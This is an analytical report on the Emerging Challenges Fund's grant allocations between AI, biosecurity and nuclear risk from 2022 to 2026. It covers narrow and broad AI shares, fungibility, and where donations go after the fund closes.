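The definition of an AI grant matters because some recipients work on several risks at once. The narrow count below includes only grants wholly about AI. The broad count also includes grants for work on AI and other subjects. The two counts are the same for 2022 and 2023, because Giving What We Can filed each of the first nine grants under a single focus area and the three from December 2023 each clearly fit one as well.

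| Period | Wholly about AI | All grants | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | $70,000 | $175,000 | 70 ÷ 175 = 40% | 40% |
| August 2023 | $220,000 + $110,000 = $330,000 | $562,000 | 330 ÷ 562 = 59% | 59% |
| December 2023 | $100,000 | $170,000 | 100 ÷ 170 = 59% | 59% |
| All of 2023 | $430,000 | $732,000 | 430 ÷ 732 = 59% | 59% |
| 2024 | $733,000 | $1,293,000 | 733 ÷ 1,293 = 57% | (733 + 150 + 150) ÷ 1,293 = 80% |
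| Total to 2024 | $1,233,000 | $2,200,000 | 1,233 ÷ 2,200 = 56% | 1,533 ÷ 2,200 = 70% |
| 2025 | Not in Longview's announcement | Not in Longview's announcement | Unknown | Probably close to 100% |
| Final round, 2026 | No report by early December | No report by early December | Unknown | Unknown |

The December 2023 figures were calculated by subtracting the five grants GWWC had already reported in August from the eight Longview Philanthropy listed for 2023. The remaining three went to FAR.AI, Blueprint Biosecurity and a joint project of Brown University and the Oregon Research Institute, and total $170,000. This assumes that Longview's list was complete.

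The earlier figures also look complete. By August 2023 the fund had announced $737,000 in grants, and Giving What We Can put donations up to then at just over $750,000, so there was little money left for unreported grants.

### Why the two counts diverged in 2024

AI-only grants grew by 70% between 2023 and 2024, while the fund's total giving grew by 77%. Their share of the total therefore fell by two percentage points, which is too little to mean much. If another $27,000 of the same total had gone to AI-only grants, their share would not have changed.

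The split of the remaining money changed more. In 2023, the other 41% all went to biosecurity or nuclear projects with no stated link to AI. In 2024, only 20% went to grants outside the broad count, and another 23% went to the Horizon Institute for Public Service and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which both work on AI and biotechnology. Those two grants replaced separate biosecurity grants, which fell from $230,000 in 2023 to nothing in 2024.

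Adding either organisation to the narrow count raises AI's share to 68%, and adding both raises it to 80%. The higher figure treats all $300,000 as AI money, which surely overstates the share. If each organisation spent half its grant on AI, the share would be 68%. Longview's table entry for Horizon does not mention AI, so a strict reader might leave Horizon out. The table also gives no subject for the talks between Americans and Chinese funded by Pacific Forum's $50,000 grant. If those talks were about AI, AI's share in the broad count would reach 84%.

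The narrow figure for 2024 also depends entirely on one decision, to fund the six European groups working on the EU's Code of Practice. Without those grants, the fund would have given $560,000 that year, none of it to a project wholly about AI. In 2023, METR alone received about half of the AI money. In a fund this small, the percentage can stay steady because a few unrelated opportunities happened to be about the right size, so a steady percentage is weak evidence that Longview was aiming for a fixed split.

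### What the other causes received

Up to the end of 2024, biosecurity projects received $290,000 and nuclear risk projects received $297,000, not counting the mixed grants and Pacific Forum.

SecureBio received $60,000 in the first round for research scientists, an air sanitisation trial and a new policy unit. In 2023 the Nuclear Threat Initiative received $100,000, mainly for a workshop on discouraging states from developing biological weapons. The Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics, which studies how diseases spread and trains epidemiologists, received $80,000 towards the salary of a research director. Blueprint Biosecurity's $50,000 went to a plan for far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that could disinfect the air in occupied rooms.

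Longview Philanthropy later reported that the Nuclear Threat Initiative's project had "shaped the Biological Weapons Convention". The convention has been in force since 1975, so Longview presumably meant that the project had shaped recent discussions about strengthening it. That is still a large claim for a $100,000 project, and the summary table contains no evidence for it.

On the nuclear side, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace received $52,000 for workshops on how a conflict might escalate to nuclear war, where participants were to estimate how likely each path was. In its one-line report of the result, Longview called the risks "highly uncertain". Brown University and the Oregon Research Institute received $20,000 for work on bias in nuclear decisions.

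Some nuclear work received more money even as AI's share grew. The most striking increase went to the Council on Strategic Risks, an American security policy institute, which received $15,000 in 2022 and $210,000 in 2024. The 2024 grant paid it to promote non-nuclear deterrence, which means discouraging an attack without threatening a nuclear response. Among recipients whose individual amounts are public, only METR received a larger grant.

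One early grant, $30,000 to the research organisation Rethink Priorities, fits none of the three causes. It funded a team that studied how best to improve the long-term future, including whether to invest in new causes. GWWC filed it under longtermist ideas. The team's research covered "established and experimental existential risk areas", which could well have included AI. Counting the whole grant as AI would raise AI's share of the first round from 40% to 57% and almost eliminate the apparent jump between 2022 and 2023.

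### Did AI prove to be the better cause?

Giving What We Can wrote that the amounts of the fund's first grants were meant to be "representative of how the fund might deploy resources across areas in the future". Of that money, 40% went to AI, 34% to biosecurity, 17% to Rethink Priorities and 9% to nuclear risk. AI received a larger share in every later period with published amounts.

GWWC had expected the fund to keep spreading its money across causes unless one showed a "persistent and notable" advantage in cost-effectiveness. Longview did not claim in its announcements of the 2024 and 2025 reports that AI had shown such an advantage. It justified the European grants by their importance, their urgency and the recipients' need for independent funding. These reasons don't involve a comparison with what the same money could have done for biosecurity.

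Staffing may explain part of the shift. Grantmakers mostly find projects in the fields they follow, so a fund that draws on their general work would tend to reflect the team's specialties. In November 2025, Longview Philanthropy said it would enter 2026 with six AI grantmakers and four nuclear grantmakers, and it mentioned none for biosecurity. It also had separate funds by then for frontier AI, digital sentience (the possibility that AI systems could have experiences) and nuclear policy. However, when the Emerging Challenges Fund closed, two of its four listed managers were nuclear specialists and only one was an AI specialist, so staffing can't explain the whole shift.

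The causes had also started to overlap. In its 2024 strategy, Longview warned that AI could make it easier for malicious actors to carry out large biological attacks. If that is right, testing whether a chatbot can help someone make a pathogen is both AI work and biosecurity work. SecureBio, which received biosecurity money in 2022, now builds such tests. A rise in the broad count can therefore mean either that Longview cared less about biology or that it approached biological risk through AI.

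### The grants after 2024

The fund's six grants in 2025 shifted further toward AI. Longview Philanthropy mentioned AI in its descriptions of nearly all of them, including the one about biology. Some may have been only partly about AI, like the mixed grants of 2024, but on the broad count AI's share was probably close to 100%.

In its closing notice, Longview Philanthropy put the fund's grants at more than $3.5 million in all. Subtracting the $2.2 million announced up to 2024 gives a rough estimate of at least $1.3 million for later grants, which is consistent with the $1.5 million that 2,171 donors contributed in 2025. If the six grants account for all of the $1.3 million, they averaged about $217,000, compared with about $129,000 in 2024 and less than $44,000 in the first round.

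Assuming the fund gave exactly $3.5 million over its whole life, AI's share was between 35% and 72% on the narrow count, which includes only projects wholly about AI, and between 44% and 81% on the broad count. The lower figures assume that none of the last $1.3 million counts as AI giving, and the higher ones assume that all of it does. Judging by Longview's descriptions of the 2025 grants, the true share on the broad count is near the top of its range. The final round could change these figures a little.

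### When another funder would have paid

These percentages show where the fund sent its money, but they are a poor guide to what a donation changed, because many of the grants were fungible. Suppose the ECF gives $100,000 to an AI research group that a foundation had been planning to support, and the foundation spends its $100,000 on nuclear policy instead. The grant raises AI's share of the fund's giving, but the donors have in effect paid for nuclear policy.

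GWWC answered this concern on its page about Longview Philanthropy's fund. It said major funders could put the freed money into other longtermist projects, "which we see as a good thing", but that donors whose values differ from those of the other funders might disagree.

That limit matters most to donors who gave specifically because of AI. GWWC suggested that donors look through Open Philanthropy's grants to see whether they shared its priorities. This advice is sensible but incomplete, because the freed money could also belong to one of the wealthy donors Longview advises, and many of Longview's recommendations to them are not public.

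Townsend offered another defence of fungible grants in GWWC's 2023 evaluation. Even when somebody else would pay, Longview might be the better funder if it could give the recipient more support and follow-up. The argument depends on funders coordinating well, so that they don't all wait for one another or pay for the same thing twice. Townsend was confident that Longview was in touch with other funders, and he had seen references to cases where they agreed on amounts together, but he had not directly checked any detailed examples.

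Some grants were probably harder for other funders to replace than others. In biosecurity, Longview supported the Nuclear Threat Initiative's workshop because it was likely the group's most promising work without other funding, and the Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics struggled to pay for an administrative post because its money from the US government and large foundations was mostly for direct research. Longview's public comments on the AI grants of 2022 and 2023 contain no argument as specific as these, although GWWC said that ARC Evals needed millions more. If the biosecurity money was harder to replace, AI's share of the fund's real effect in those years was lower than its share of the dollars.

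Joint funding makes AI's share even harder to determine. Longview Philanthropy marked five of the eight projects from 2023 as having received extra money from its Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund or one of its partners. They included the Harvard lab and METR, which together received $330,000 of that year's $430,000 for AI. Longview's table appears to leave out the extra money, since the amounts for three of the five match GWWC's earlier figures for the ECF alone. AI's share of all the funding Longview arranged for these projects could have been quite different.

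In 2024 the only project with this mark was Pacific Forum, whose $50,000 might include a partner's money. Leaving out the whole grant would raise the narrow share only from 57% to 59%.

### Larger funds for AI work

In 2023, donors who cared mainly about AI could also give to the Long-Term Future Fund, run by EA Funds. Townsend found that its grants included more on AI risk than the ECF's. It tended to make many small grants to individuals and new projects, whereas the ECF made a few larger ones to established organisations. He thought a donation to the Long-Term Future Fund was more likely to pay for something that would otherwise go unfunded, while one to the ECF was more likely to replace money from funders such as Open Philanthropy. He found no clear reason to think that an extra dollar would do more good in one fund than in the other.

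The Long-Term Future Fund is closing too. EA Funds has replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which focuses on technical AI safety and AI governance. For now, the new fund will support biosecurity and nuclear work only where it involves AI. The ECF had come close to this by 2025, but without an explicit rule.

Longview's private Frontier AI Fund is far larger than the ECF ever was. It raised $20 million in its first nine months, from December 2024 to September 2025, and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations, an average of more than $600,000 each. That $11.1 million is about three times what the ECF gave to all causes in four years, and nine times its AI-only grants up to the end of 2024.

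The narrow and broad counts differ by only $300,000 in 2024, less than 3% of what the private fund paid out in those nine months. AI's share of the ECF is useful to its donors, but it is very weak evidence of how Longview divided all the money it directed.

### Where donations go now

When Longview Philanthropy closed the ECF, it directed donors to Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund but said it had not evaluated that fund in depth. Giving What We Can says donations that reached the fund before October 2026 still go to the ECF and the Long-Term Future Fund, for each to spend in a final round.

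GWWC hasn't yet decided where donations from October onwards will go. It approached eight grantmakers it might rely on instead, and only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was ready for an evaluation in 2026. GWWC aimed to have the results by December. If they are good, that fund will probably receive part of the money, but GWWC doesn't expect to give it everything, because nuclear policy is only one way to reduce catastrophic risk.

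The rest will wait for more evaluations in early 2027. EA Funds has agreed to let GWWC evaluate the Transformative AI Fund, and GWWC expects to return to quarterly grants from the second quarter. If no grantmaker passes, GWWC's researchers will consult experts and choose projects themselves. If former ECF donors follow Longview's suggestion, the first grants from the new money may therefore go to nuclear policy, with nothing for AI until well into 2027. Donors who don't want to wait can give directly to the Transformative AI Fund, which GWWC lists on its platform but does not yet recommend.
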